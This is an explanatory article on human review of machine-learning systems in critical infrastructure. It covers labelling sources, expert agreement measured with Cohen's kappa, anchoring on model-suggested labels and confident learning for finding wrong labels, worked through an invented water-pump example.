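# Human review of machine-learning systems in critical infrastructure, from data labelling to operation

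## Where machine learning is used in infrastructure and where people check it

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would endanger or seriously disrupt a society, such as electricity, water and transport. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's page *CyberSentry Program* lists power and water supply, bank accounts and medical care among the things a successful attack on these systems could hit. These services run on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Examples include a programmable controller that opens a valve and the screen on which an operator watches the level in a tank. NIST, the US standards institute, counts industrial control systems, building automation and transportation systems as OT and notes that OT is found in all critical infrastructures.

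OT produces a steady stream of measurements, and utilities, railways and security agencies have begun to apply machine learning to them. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rules from examples instead of having an engineer write them, so reading its code reveals little about how it will behave on a real pump. People therefore check it at many points, from data labelling to daily operation, and a check at one point often depends on what somebody recorded at an earlier one.

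### Four uses

Fault detection means noticing that equipment has stopped working properly. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, reports that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, but it cites a vendor's article for this. The size of the benefit is uncertain. Enlit World, a trade outlet, reports a claim by the International Energy Agency (IEA) that AI-based fault detection can shorten outages by 30 to 50%. This figure describes what the technique can achieve, which is a weaker claim than an average measured across utilities.

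In attack detection, the model looks for signs of an intruder. CISA's CyberSentry programme monitors infrastructure networks, and CISA lists a model for it that helps analysts search large volumes of data from office and OT networks for anomalies as they hunt for threats. CISA gives the project's stage as "Initiation", so the listing is not evidence of a working service. Testimony by a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory official, reported in IT Brew's *Experts urge action on OT as key partnerships face expiration* (2025), suggests that the whole programme was on hold in July 2025.

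Machine-learning models do part of the work of visual inspection. For example, a drone photographs the insulators on a power line, and a model marks the pictures that seem to show a crack. An inspector looks at the marked pictures and decides whether to send a crew.

Predictive maintenance is the attempt to find failing parts before they fail. Utilities have traditionally inspected equipment on a fixed schedule, which the IEA describes as wasteful when the visit comes too early and worse when it comes too late. The energy company E.ON has built an algorithm that predicts when medium-voltage cables need replacing. In a pilot that New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA, 2025) ran with Google, staff fitted ordinary smartphones to subway cars to record vibration and sound. The pilot collected 335 million sensor readings and 1,200 hours of audio, which Google's software combined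 with the MTA's database of track defects. When the model highlights a stretch of track, an inspector goes there to confirm or reject the problem, and the finding is used to train the model further.

### A pump example, and two ways to score a model

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A water utility has 10,000 one-hour windows of pump sensor data, with readings such as vibration, motor current, flow and pressure. Of these windows, 200 contain a real fault and the other 9,800 contain none. The utility wants a model that flags any new window containing a fault.

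To train it, the utility needs labels. A label is the answer that somebody attaches to a data example for training or testing, here "fault" or "normal". Suppose the finished model flags 650 of the 10,000 windows, and 160 of those contain a real fault. Two measures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of real faults that the model flags: 160 of 200, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real faults: 160 of 650, or about 25%.

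Three in four flags are false alarms, although the model wrongly flags only 490 of the 9,800 normal windows, or 5%. This happens because faults are rare, so a small error rate on the many normal windows produces more flags than a high success rate on the few faulty ones. Accuracy, the share of all windows that the model gets right, does not reveal the problem, since a model that never flagged anything would score 98%, compared with 94.7% for this one.

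The MTA's announcement gives only one performance figure, a Google executive's statement that the system identified 92% of the defect locations that track inspectors had found. This is in effect recall. The announcement gives no precision figure, so readers can't tell how many walks along the track ended at sound rail. The 92% is also calculated by treating the inspectors' findings as the truth, so a defect that both the inspectors and the model missed would not change it. Labels used to score a model are called reference labels, and they may contain errors.

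### The pipeline and its reviewers

*Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022), a general review that does not cover infrastructure, describes three stages that involve people: preparing the data, building the model, and assessing and explaining it. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023), written at the German Aerospace Center about work such as air traffic control, adds the stage when a person uses the model's results. At a utility, people also have to approve the system before it is used in the plant and decide when to retrain it. The job titles below vary between organisations.

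*Collecting data.* An engineer who knows the plant works with a data specialist to decide which sensors to record, how often and over what period. They also decide which readings to discard, such as those from weeks when a flow meter was broken. These choices are hard to correct later. If the pump has no vibration sensor, for example, later reviewers can't check whether vibration mattered.

*Labelling.* A maintenance technician or engineer decides which windows contain a fault, usually with the help of repair records. They may also add a root-cause label, which records which component was responsible and when. Wang and colleagues include paid online crowd workers among the people who label data in general, but a crowd worker who can recognise a dog in a photograph has little basis for judging whether an hour of motor-current data contains a fault.

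*Training.* The developer chooses the type of model and its inputs. An engineer can help by pointing out which inputs are physically connected to a fault and which only happened to vary with it in the past.

During testing, the developer, or preferably someone who did not build the model, runs the model on data windows left out of training and compares its flags with the reference labels. That person then decides whether recall and precision are good enough to proceed.

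*Explaining.* An explanation describes why a model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general. Theis and colleagues call the first kind local and the second global. A common local form is the attribution, which scores each input's influence on the output; for a flagged window, it might rank motor current first and flow second. Developers and plant engineers read these explanations to decide whether the model relies on sensible evidence. According to Theis and colleagues, developers want to know about a model's internal operations, whereas end users want to know about its results and behaviour, so one explanation may not suit both groups.

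The faithfulness of an explanation is the degree to which it describes what the model actually computes, while its plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a person. Suppose the pump model reacts to motor current, but the explanation software gives the top score to vibration. An engineer who knows that worn bearings vibrate will find this convincing and learn something false about the model. A faithful explanation may instead show the model reacting to the outdoor temperature, which the engineer finds absurd but useful because it exposes a fault in the model. The European aviation regulator's definition of explainability, which Theis and colleagues quote, calls for "understandable and relevant information" on how a system reaches its results. The definition implies, but does not state, that this information should be accurate.

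*Approving.* The manager responsible for the plant, usually with a safety engineer, decides whether the system may enter service, on which equipment, and what it may do there. This decision relies on validation, which means gathering evidence that a system is fit for its intended use in its real setting. The evidence includes test scores and a trial on the utility's own pumps. The trial matters because a model can pass every test on stored data and still fail on a live feed where readings arrive late or not at all.

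During operation, a control-room operator or maintenance planner receives each flag and decides whether to stop the pump, send somebody to look, or dismiss the flag. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's alerts or lack of alerts despite available evidence to the contrary, can weaken this check.

When a model is retrained, the developer and the maintenance team decide which cases from operation to add to the training data and whether the new version should replace the old one. In the New York pilot, the track inspector checks on foot whether a piece of rail needs repair, and the finding also becomes a label for the next version of the model.

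The utility does not always employ all these people. Stewart and colleagues describe large utilities that test AI tools on their own testbeds and with research institutions. They also describe smaller utilities that often buy products with the model already built in and lack the bargaining power to have it changed. A small utility's vendor may have collected and labelled the data and trained the model, perhaps on other people's equipment, in which case the utility's engineers first see the model when they have to approve it.

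### Approving each action and supervising a system

A system has a human in the loop when a person's judgement is a required step in building or using it. Theis and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for any mechanism of human oversight at any stage of a system's life. The strict sense is worth keeping for systems in operation, because it distinguishes between two arrangements that both fit the looser sense.

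When operator approval is required, the pump model recommends a shutdown and the pump keeps running until an operator agrees. Under supervisory control, the controller stops the pump as soon as the model raises a flag, while an operator watches and can step in. Theis and colleagues describe supervisory control as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. If the operator is busy, absent or mistaken about what is going on, nothing happens under approval, whereas under supervision the action goes ahead. Theis and colleagues also point out that supervision takes the operator out of the inner control loop, sometimes for long periods, so the operator may have to work out the situation before stepping in.

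Requiring human approval is often the safer choice for a pump, but some equipment has to act too quickly for that. The protective devices that disconnect a faulty power line, for example, act in a fraction of a second. Stewart and colleagues suggest that such high-consequence actions may need hybrid designs with a fallback and manual conditions, whereas a customer's energy report can be more automated. Where nobody can approve the individual action, people have to check the system earlier, during testing and when deciding whether to put it into service, which makes those stages more important.

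### Why infrastructure is a hard setting

Well-run equipment seldom fails, so a utility has few examples of faults, which are the examples a model most needs. If the water utility sets aside a fifth of its windows for testing, the test set has 2,000 windows, about 40 of them faulty. A model that catches 32 has a measured recall of 80%, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. Even this range is optimistic, because it treats the 40 faulty windows as independent. A bearing that grinds for two days before anyone stops the pump fills 48 windows, so the utility's 200 faulty windows might come from a dozen breakdowns. Dangerous cases are even rarer, and CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies, notes that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture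 in data.

Equipment also differs between sites. Two pumping stations may have pumps of different makes and ages, with sensors in different places, so a vibration level that is normal at one may be a warning at the other. Stewart and colleagues write that models need tuning to the environment they run in. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a plan for NIST guidance, lists legacy systems and physically distributed assets among the conditions that risk management has to fit. Good results at one station therefore give a reviewer only weak evidence about how a model will perform at the next.

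Conditions can also change at the same site. The utility may replace an impeller, or a dry summer may make the pumps run longer hours. Drift is a change in equipment, operation or environment that makes live data differ from the training data. Because of drift, the evidence behind an approval given in March may no longer describe the plant in September.

Finally, errors have physical effects. A missed fault can destroy a motor or cut off a district's water, and a false alarm can send a crew out at night or stop a healthy pump that people need. These effects also limit experiments, since a utility can't damage working pumps to collect more examples of faults.

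### A record of the true cause

The pump model correctly flags a window labelled "fault", and the attribution gives motor current as the main reason. An engineer then has to judge whether that reason is also correct. A worn bearing or a jammed impeller can raise the motor current, and a defective current sensor can produce the same reading when nothing is wrong with the pump's moving parts. If the label is only "fault", the engineer can judge only the explanation's plausibility, meaning whether it sounds reasonable.

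If the technician had written "jammed impeller, from 14:20", the engineer could check whether the highest scores fall on the readings that a jammed impeller would disturb, and whether they begin at about that time. A person can check an explanation only against a record of the true cause, and for most windows the only such record is the one made at labelling. Faithfulness is a partial exception, because a developer can test it on the model itself by altering an input and watching whether the output changes. That test shows what the model relies on, but the developer still needs the record of what happened to the pump to judge whether the model ought to rely on it.

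This limit affects every later stage. The tester can score the model's flags but not its reasons. The manager who approves the system has evidence that it detects faults, but no evidence that its reasons for flagging them will hold at another station. The operator who reads "motor current" beside an alarm may send the crew to the wrong part. If the crew then closes the job as "fault confirmed", the next training set has the same gap as the first.

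Gaps in maintenance records are harder to fill later. A technician with the pump open can note the component and the time in about a minute. A year later, the part has been scrapped, and an engineer has to try to reconstruct the cause from sensor traces and a one-line work order, which may not be possible. The technician can also record the wrong cause, which would lead a reviewer to reject a correct explanation.

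## How infrastructure data are labelled and how far experts agree

To get labels for the pump model, a utility usually starts with records that its staff made for another purpose. A repair crew writes a ticket to close a job, and an operator writes a log so that the next shift knows what happened. Anyone who turns these records into labels needs to know where they tend to be wrong.

### Five sources of labels

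*Maintenance tickets* are strong evidence that a fault existed, because somebody opened the machine, but weak evidence of when it began. If a bearing grinds for 48 hours and the utility labels only the last hour "fault", the training data will include 47 hours of grinding labelled "normal", which teaches the model to classify a failing bearing as healthy. Tickets also omit faults that nobody noticed. An entry such as "bearing replaced" may refer to a worn bearing, or to a working one that the crew changed because the pump was already open.

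*Operator logs* show what the plant was doing, but the times they give are often very rough. Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026), in *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, found this when studying the burial of power cables between offshore wind turbines. For one cable, the crew's daily report gave a working period of nearly three hours, but sensor readings showed that trenching had started many minutes after the reported time. The researchers stopped relying on the reports for timing and used position data instead, taking the working period as the longest stretch over which the machine moved steadily forward along the cable route.

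Inspectors label images by drawing boxes or outlines around visible damage. They miss some damage and differ on where to draw the edges of the rest. A "no defect" label means only that the inspector saw no damage in that photograph, which may show only one side of an insulator.

In *staged attacks*, engineers at a test plant falsify a sensor reading or open a valve and note the time. The labels include the true cause, but their timing requires judgement. A tank may take an hour to return to its usual level after the attack ends, and somebody has to decide whether to label that hour "attack" or "normal". The data also cover only attacks the engineers thought of, on a plant that may differ from the one where the model will run.

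*Rules written by engineers* produce labels automatically, for example by marking every window in which a bearing exceeds a set temperature. They cost little and are consistent, but a wrong threshold causes the same error throughout the data.

### A labelling rule for subsea cables

The cable study shows how much judgement such a rule requires. A remotely operated vehicle moves along the seabed, loosens the soil with water jets and presses the cable into the trench with an arm called the aft cable guide. If the force on the cable passes a safety limit, the guide retracts to protect it. If this leaves the cable too shallow, the crew has to make a costly second pass over the partly buried cable.

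Retractions would be the obvious thing to label, but the load rarely reached the limit. Scaramuzza and Tamburri labelled sudden surges in the load instead. For each reading, their rule calculates the mean load over a window of time and the standard deviation, which measures how much the load varies around that mean. The reading is a peak if

load > mean + *k* × standard deviation.

They used windows of 600 and 1,200 seconds centred on the reading, with *k* set at 2.5, to find short spikes and broader rises. A third window covered only the 30 seconds before the reading, with *k* set at 3, to find surges after a calm period.

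Suppose the load averages 10 units with a standard deviation of 2. At *k* = 2.5, the threshold is 15, so a reading of 17 is a peak. If the standard deviation were 4 instead, the threshold would be 20 and the same reading would be normal, even though the force on the cable is identical. An engineer could defend this difference because the crew worried most about sudden change, but could also defend a fixed limit.

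Scaramuzza and Tamburri acknowledge that their field has no standard definition of a harmful peak. They chose *k* and the window lengths by trial and note that another definition could change which events count. Their model predicted peaks up to three minutes ahead with an AUC of 0.84, meaning it would score a randomly chosen peak above a randomly chosen non-peak 84% of the time. The AUC measures how well the model predicts the rule's labels, so it is evidence about danger to cables only if the rule's peaks are in fact dangerous. They leave a dedicated study of the rule to future work.

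The researchers also tested beliefs collected from four experts. One widely held belief was that speeding up the vehicle would raise the load, but changes in speed had no consistent effect on peak loads, possibly because crews speed up only when conditions are good. If an engineer had written a rule that labelled every acceleration as risky, the model would have learned the experts' mistake.

### Labelling by hand

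When people assign the labels themselves, the utility first has to define its classes, before anyone looks at the data. *Smartphone-Based, Field-Deployed AI Inspection System for Power Distribution Infrastructure* (2026) describes a project in which experts set the defect categories, the visual criteria and the boundaries of each structure in advance. A pole counted as leaning if it deviated visibly and consistently from vertical, judged against the ground line and other fixed structures in the picture. Two people can still disagree about a slight lean, because the definition doesn't specify an angle. The project also labelled only poles whose top and base were clearly identifiable. This makes the labels more dependable, but tests on such poles don't show how well a model handles the partly hidden ones on real streets.

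For the pump, a workable definition of "fault" might be a condition that would lead the maintenance engineer to order a repair. The engineers also need a third answer, "cannot tell", so that they don't have to guess.

Written guidelines then settle the borderline cases, preferably with an example of each. *Pixel-Level Pavement Distress Assessment Using Instance Segmentation* (2026), which covers crack detection in road surfaces, shows the effect of leaving a case unsettled. Alligator cracking is a connected network of cracks. In one image the model outlined the whole network as a single defect, while the reference labels divided it into several. The model had found the full damaged area, but its defect count did not match the labels. The pump guidelines would similarly need to specify whether a broken current sensor counts as a pump fault, and whether a worn bearing is still a fault if its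 repair is already in next month's plan.

Agreement can be measured by having two people label the same examples independently. *RipBench* (2026) does this with images of rip currents, which are outside infrastructure. Two experts each labelled 200 frames that the other had already labelled, without seeing the earlier labels. The overlap between their outlines was the area inside both divided by the area inside either. The experts agreed on 95 to 98% of the currents when the required overlap was 0.5, but on only 52 to 68% when it was 0.75.

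Earlier reviewers had already decided that a current was present in every sampled frame, so these figures measure agreement on its outline, not on whether there is one. They are still relevant to scoring crack detectors. If experts match each other's outlines only about 60% of the time under a strict test, a model's low score on that test may be due as much to unclear edges as to any fault in the model.

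### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose the water utility gives two engineers the same 1,000 pump windows. A random sample of that size would contain about 20 faults, too few to compare the engineers' judgement, so the utility includes more windows from the days before known repairs. The engineers answer as follows.

| | Engineer B: fault | Engineer B: normal |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer A: fault | 30 | 20 |
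| Engineer A: normal | 20 | 930 |

The two engineers agree on 960 windows, a raw agreement of 96%. Much of this agreement would arise by chance, because each engineer labels 95% of windows "normal" and 5% "fault". If they assigned these labels at random in the same proportions, both would say "fault" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of windows and "normal" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%.

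Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.055 / 0.095, or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), which deals with images of the eye, uses the customary bands, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These bands are conventions, and a utility can't use them to judge whether its labels are good enough for a pump. The maintenance manager may find it more useful to know that the two engineers agreed on only 30 of the 70 windows that at least one of them called faulty.

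Kappa also depends on how common faults are in the sample. If the engineers had both said "fault" on 480 windows and "normal" on another 480, and split the other 40 as before, raw agreement would again be 96% but kappa would be 0.92. A utility should report the share of faults in its sample along with kappa, and be careful about comparing values from different samples.

Unlike kappa, the table shows whether the disagreements run mostly in one direction. Suppose engineer A had called all 40 disputed windows faulty and engineer B had called them normal. Kappa would still be about 0.58, but the one-sided split would suggest that A applies a lower threshold, which a clearer guideline may fix. An even split suggests that the windows themselves are hard to judge, and the engineers may need another source of evidence, such as a repair ticket.

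### Settling disputes and recording what is known

A third person, usually a more senior engineer, then settles the 40 disputed windows. This person should hear both engineers' reasons before deciding, because a dispute sometimes exposes a gap in the guidelines that also affects windows the two engineers agreed on. A few dozen of the agreed windows are worth reviewing too, since two engineers with the same training can make the same mistake. Software that searches a finished dataset for suspicious labels can help later, but it does not replace this discussion.

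The utility should keep the two original answers after adjudication. A window that two engineers disputed is a poor test of whether a model is right, and a developer can only treat it differently if the dispute is on record. *CRACKS* (2024), a dataset of geological faults in images of underground rock, also records how certain people were of their labels. An expert, a group of practitioners and a group of novices marked the faults and indicated which ones they were certain of. Some images were repeated to show how consistent each person's answers were. When only confident marks were compared, the practitioners' marks were much closer to one another than the novices' were, on one measure of distance.

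The last entries are the root-cause label and the evidence for it. A technician who saw the jammed impeller has better evidence than one who inferred the jam from a rise in current, and anyone who uses the label later needs to know which happened. If nobody knows the cause, "unknown" is a more useful entry than a guess.

### How often infrastructure inspectors disagree

Trained inspectors can give the same part of a bridge different ratings. For the US Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten tasks on seven bridges, with the same tools and instructions. In the routine inspections, they rated the condition of each bridge's deck, superstructure and substructure. On average, each part received four or five different ratings. Using a statistical model, the researchers predicted that 68%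 of ratings would fall within one point of the average and 95% within two.

The inspectors did worse at finding specific defects. According to the Federal Highway Administration, only 3.9% of weld inspections correctly identified signs of cracking. In another task, 22 teams estimated how much of a concrete deck had delaminated, meaning that its layers had separated. Six teams came within 5 percentage points of the figure determined by the agency's test centre. The researchers suspected that the ratings were defined too coarsely, which is a problem in the first step of labelling. Results also seemed to depend on the inspector's eyesight, the light, fear of traffic and how rushed the inspector was. The test is 25 years old and its inspectors were not labelling data for a model, but a bridge authority that trains a model on its inspection archive uses similar records as labels.

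Sewer inspectors watch video from a camera that travels through the pipe. In *The consistency of visual sewer inspection data*, Dirksen, Clemens and colleagues (2011) used examination results from inspection courses, everyday inspection records and repeated readings of the same results. They found that inspectors missed about 25% of defects and reported defects that were not there only a few percent of the time. If these errors carry over to a training set, its "defect" labels will be mostly correct, but many real defects will be labelled "no defect".

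Caradot, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of uncertainties in sewer condition assessment*, used city-wide records from Braunschweig, Germany, to compare repeat inspections of 891 pipes. Inspectors had examined each pipe twice within three years, too short a time for much real decay. A formula assigned each pipe to one of four condition classes based on the defects inspectors recorded. More than a third of the pipes received a different class the second time. Kappa, calculated from the published table of repeat inspections, is about 0.44. This simple version counts a difference of one class as heavily as a difference of three.

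Nobody knew the true condition of the pipes, so Caradot and colleagues looked for the error rates that would best reproduce the pattern of repeat inspection results. They estimated that inspections rate about 21% of the worst pipes too favourably, and that 68% of the pipes given the worst class belong there. The errors largely cancelled out across the whole network, where inspections put about 14% of pipes in the worst class and about 12% belonged there. The totals help a city plan its overall budget, but a model learns from individual pipes, and many of those are labelled wrongly. The estimate assumes that the two inspections were independent. If the same dirt or poor lighting hid a crack both times, the real error rate is higher.

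The amount of disagreement varies by place. Caradot and colleagues cite a study of another German city in which over half the sewers changed class between inspections, and a study of 25 km of Portuguese trunk sewers in which a quarter did. Inspectors in the Portuguese study were highly consistent about the most severe defects.

Nepomuceno, Vardanega and colleagues (2023) found something similar for bridges in *Viability of bridge inspectors determining defect ratings using photographic images*. Ten people in the UK each rated the defects on one bridge using photographs from earlier inspections. They rated defects more severely than the inspectors who had visited the bridges, with a mean of 2.55 against 2.19 on a five-point scale, and agreement was closer for the more severe defects. The study can't establish which group was right, but it suggests that labels made from photographs and labels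 made on site may follow different standards, so a utility that mixes them should record how each label was made.

In *Accuracy of visual inspection of flood defences*, Klerk, Kanning and colleagues had 22 inspectors examine four sections of flood defence for damage such as animal burrows. The chance of detection varied significantly with both the type of damage and the inspector. A single error rate for all experts would therefore be misleading, and a utility has to know which faults its labellers tend to miss.

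### When to call a specialist

Experience seems to help less than expected in noticing defects. TU Delft's lecture slides, *Sewer Asset Management*, report that experienced and inexperienced sewer inspectors miss defects and record false ones at the same rates, and attribute the misses to there being more visual information than people can process. The bridge evidence favours experience slightly more, since the number of inspections a person did each year was among the factors that appeared to correlate with results in detailed inspections. Experts probably have a larger advantage in tasks that depend on knowledge of the equipment, such as defining the classes or working out why the motor current rose.

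Labelling is dull and takes up expensive expert time. In the position paper *Machine Teaching by Domain Experts*, Pinhanez (2019) collects evidence that labellers become bored, make frequent mistakes and change their interpretation of a category over time, and adds that senior experts seem to dislike the task intensely. At one minute per window, one engineer would need about 167 hours to label all 10,000 pump windows, and having two engineers label every window would take about 333 hours in total. Double-labelling only the 1,000 windows in the enriched set takes about 33 hours, plus less than seven hours for the senior engineer to spend ten minutes on each of the 40 disputes.

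The utility can reduce the cost by sending only some windows to a specialist. Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, propose this for defence imagery, where a model suggests labels and experts receive the examples that are ambiguous, novel or high-risk. They would label an example only if

expected improvement in the model / cost of labelling > a chosen threshold.

An image of a partly hidden surveillance aircraft that the model misclassifies as a cargo plane would pass this test, even though it takes an expert's time, but a clear picture of an ordinary airliner would not. Both authors work for organisations concerned with training data, and their evidence does not come from infrastructure.

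The rule has two weaknesses for a utility. First, it estimates the improvement from signs such as the model's uncertainty and its past errors. If the model labels a failing pump healthy with high confidence, the rule may never send that window to a specialist. Sending the specialist a random sample of apparently ordinary windows, regardless of the rule, gives some protection. Second, the formula has no separate term for harm. A missed fault on the only pump serving a hospital matters more than one on a pump with a spare, so the utility has to either count dangerous errors more heavily when it measures improvement or always send windows from critical equipment to the specialist.

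### Labels suggested by a model

A model can also propose a label that a person accepts or corrects. *An annotation assistant for monitoring the electrical grid using aerial images* (Benlliure-Jimenez, Penate-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for power lines in Spain, already in commercial use, with 60,000 images from over 530 lines. The model draws boxes on images where its confidence is high, and an expert accepts or rejects each one. The expert corrects the rejected images by hand, and the model learns from the corrections. This method is at least 2.67 times faster than fully manual labelling.

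Benlliure-Jimenez and colleagues describe the labels as guaranteed correct because an expert reviews every image. That is true only if the expert notices wrong suggestions, and a time saving is not evidence of that. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a first suggestion, and it is a form of automation bias when the suggestion comes from a machine. It may be strongest where the model has drawn no box, because the expert must then find the defect unaided. Cook and Klawa cite more encouraging work from 2021, in which the developers of a labelling assistant reported labelling at two to six times the manual speed with equivalent quality.

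Anchoring can make a model look better than it is. Suppose the enriched thousand contains 50 real faults, and the model marks 35 of them as faults and labels the other 15 "normal". An engineer confirms the 35 and corrects only 5 of the 15 mistakes, so the finished labels contain 40 faults. Measured against those labels, the model's recall is 35 out of 40, or 87.5%, but its true recall is 35 out of 50, or 70%. A second engineer who saw the same suggestions would probably repeat some of the same errors, and kappa would rise even though the labels were worse. For the same reason, a falling rate of disagreement between reviewers and the model, which Cook and Klawa treat as a sign of progress, may mean that the model has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking.

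This problem also arises when language models label written records. A utility might use one to read thousands of old repair tickets and propose a cause for each. For a ticket that reads "pump noisy, fixed", the model may propose "bearing" because noisy pumps often have worn bearings, even though the ticket itself doesn't support any particular cause. If the technician accepts the proposal, the model's guess becomes the root-cause label.

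A utility can measure anchoring among its own staff before it relies on suggested labels. It can show suggestions for a random half of the windows and include some that it knows are wrong. If engineers find 80% of faults unaided but only 50% of the faults that the model has labelled "normal", the suggestions are causing them to miss faults. Having engineers enter an answer before they see the suggestion avoids most of this effect but also loses most of the time saved. This is usually worthwhile for the windows that will be used to test the model.

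## Finding and correcting wrong labels

A utility that has kept repair records for years has many labels that nobody double-checked. Rechecking all 10,000 pump windows would take one engineer about 167 hours, so developers use software to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong and ask an engineer to check those. Wrong labels in the training data can train a model to make mistakes, and those in the test data make its score misleading.

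### How a few wrong labels distort a test

Suppose the technicians labelled 20 of the 200 faulty windows "normal" and 49 of the 9,800 healthy windows "fault". That makes 69 wrong labels in 10,000, an error rate of 0.7%. The reference labels now show 229 faults, of which 180 are real.

A perfect detector flags exactly the 200 real faults. Only 180 of those windows are labelled "fault", so its measured precision is 180/200, or 90%. A total of 229 windows are labelled "fault", so its measured recall is 180/229, or 78.6%. A manager would wrongly conclude that one flag in ten is a false alarm and that the detector misses about a fifth of all faults. The distortion is large because faults are rare. The 49 healthy windows mislabelled "fault" are only 0.5% of all healthy windows but 21% of the windows labelled "fault".

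Wrong labels can make an imperfect model look better than it is. The pump model that flags 650 windows catches 160 of the 200 faults, or 80%. If the 40 faults it misses include the 20 that the technicians overlooked, and it flags all 49 healthy windows that they marked as faulty, it appears to catch 209 of 229 faults, or 91%.

| Detector | True recall | Measured recall | True precision | Measured precision |
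|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 100% | 78.6% | 100% | 90% |
| Pump model that shares the technicians' mistakes | 80% | 91.3% | 24.6% | 32.2% |
| Exact copy of the labels | 90% | 100% | 78.6% | 100% |

A model's errors are likely to match errors in the test labels when the same technicians labelled both the training data and the test data. The model learns their labelling habits from the training data, and its score improves when it repeats them on the test data.

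Strict acceptance targets make wrong labels more harmful. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) compares inspection models for manufactured parts using a measure from industry, the share of good parts a model passes when it may miss only 2% of the defective ones. If the same limit applied to the 229 pump faults the technicians labelled, a detector would have to flag at least 225 of them. Only 180 are real, so it would have to repeat at least 45 of the technicians' mistakes.

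Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that an average of at least 3.3% of the test labels were wrong across ten widely used machine-learning datasets of images, text and sound. They also showed that a smaller model could outperform a larger one on corrected labels if the originally mislabelled examples made up a slightly larger share of the test set.

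Infrastructure tests are often more sensitive to wrong labels, because they contain so few separate events. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, compared models on five public datasets, including recordings from two water testbeds, SWaT and WADI. They used the second half of each recording as the test. In WADI, that half contains six anomalous events. In another dataset, Water, it contains only one, lasting 77 of 34,631 time steps, so mistiming its label would affect every model's score.

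### Confident learning step by step

The best-known way to find suspect labels is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in a 2021 paper of that name. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) gives its steps as formulas. The example below applies them to the pump data, using invented predictions.

The developer splits the 10,000 windows into five groups of 2,000, trains a model on four groups and uses it to predict the labels in the fifth, and repeats this until every window has a prediction. Each prediction is out-of-sample, meaning that it comes from a model that was not trained on that window. Otherwise, the model can memorise a wrong label and then reproduce it. All the hours of one breakdown should go into the same group, or the model may learn the mistake from the neighbouring hours.

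*Set a threshold for each class.* The threshold is

threshold for a class = average probability that the model gives to that class, over all examples with that label.

Suppose the 229 windows labelled "fault" receive an average fault probability of 0.60, and the 9,771 labelled "normal" receive an average normal probability of 0.95. These averages are the thresholds for the two classes. A single threshold for both would work badly, because a model trained on few faults tends to give even real faults modest probabilities.

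To estimate how many labels are wrong, the developer now counts the windows whose probability exceeds one of the thresholds. A window with a fault probability of 0.72 counts as "probably fault", whatever its label. One with a fault probability of 0.03 has a normal probability of 0.97 and counts as "probably normal". A window with a fault probability of 0.40 exceeds neither threshold and is not counted.

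| | Probably fault | Probably normal | Total counted | All windows with this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "fault" | 120 | 30 | 150 | 229 |
| Labelled "normal" | 16 | 7,984 | 8,000 | 9,771 |

The 30 and the 16 are the likely mistakes. To allow for the windows that dropped out, the method scales each row up to its full size:

- wrong "fault" labels: 30/150 × 229 ≈ 46
- wrong "normal" labels: 16/8,000 × 9,771 ≈ 20

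The estimate is therefore 66 wrong labels, close to the true 69. Real data will seldom work out so neatly.

To rank the suspect windows, the developer looks up the probability that the model gave to each window's existing label. One variant selects the 46 "fault" windows and the 20 "normal" windows where this probability is lowest. Another selects the 46 windows in the two mismatched cells of the table.

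An engineer should check the suspect labels, because many turn out to be correct. When Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had people check the suspects from their ten datasets, the checkers confirmed only about half as errors. Checking 66 windows at ten minutes each takes an engineer 11 hours. The engineer should have the sensor traces and repair records, and should decide before seeing the model's answer to avoid anchoring on it.

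### How many errors the software misses

Pickler and colleagues compared confident learning with other methods of detecting wrong labels on twelve datasets of images and tabular measurements. Each method flagged as many labels as there were errors in the dataset. If 20% of the labels were wrong, for example, the researchers took the 20% that the method ranked as most suspicious and calculated the share of wrong labels missing from that group.

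On the datasets with naturally occurring mistakes, the methods missed a large share of the wrong labels. For clothing photographs, 38% of which had wrong labels, the versions of confident learning with out-of-sample predictions missed 33 to 42% of the errors. For food photographs, about 19% of which had wrong labels, they missed 44 to 66%. The method that Pickler and colleagues recommend as a default missed 28% of the errors in the clothing photographs and 35% in the food photographs.

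That method averages the model's probabilities for each example over every pass through the data, then compares the given label with the most probable alternative. This works because a model usually learns general patterns before it memorises wrong labels, so its early predictions still contradict many of them. The method needs only one training run, whereas the five-group procedure above needs five.

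The results also cast doubt on the first step of confident learning, which is to compute out-of-sample predictions. These predictions did not consistently improve detection, and they made it worse for most methods outside confident learning. Pickler and colleagues suggest that this is because each model trains on less data and probabilities from different models may not be comparable. Out-of-sample predictions did help on three datasets where the model had memorised many wrong labels, but only for methods that use information from a single point in training.

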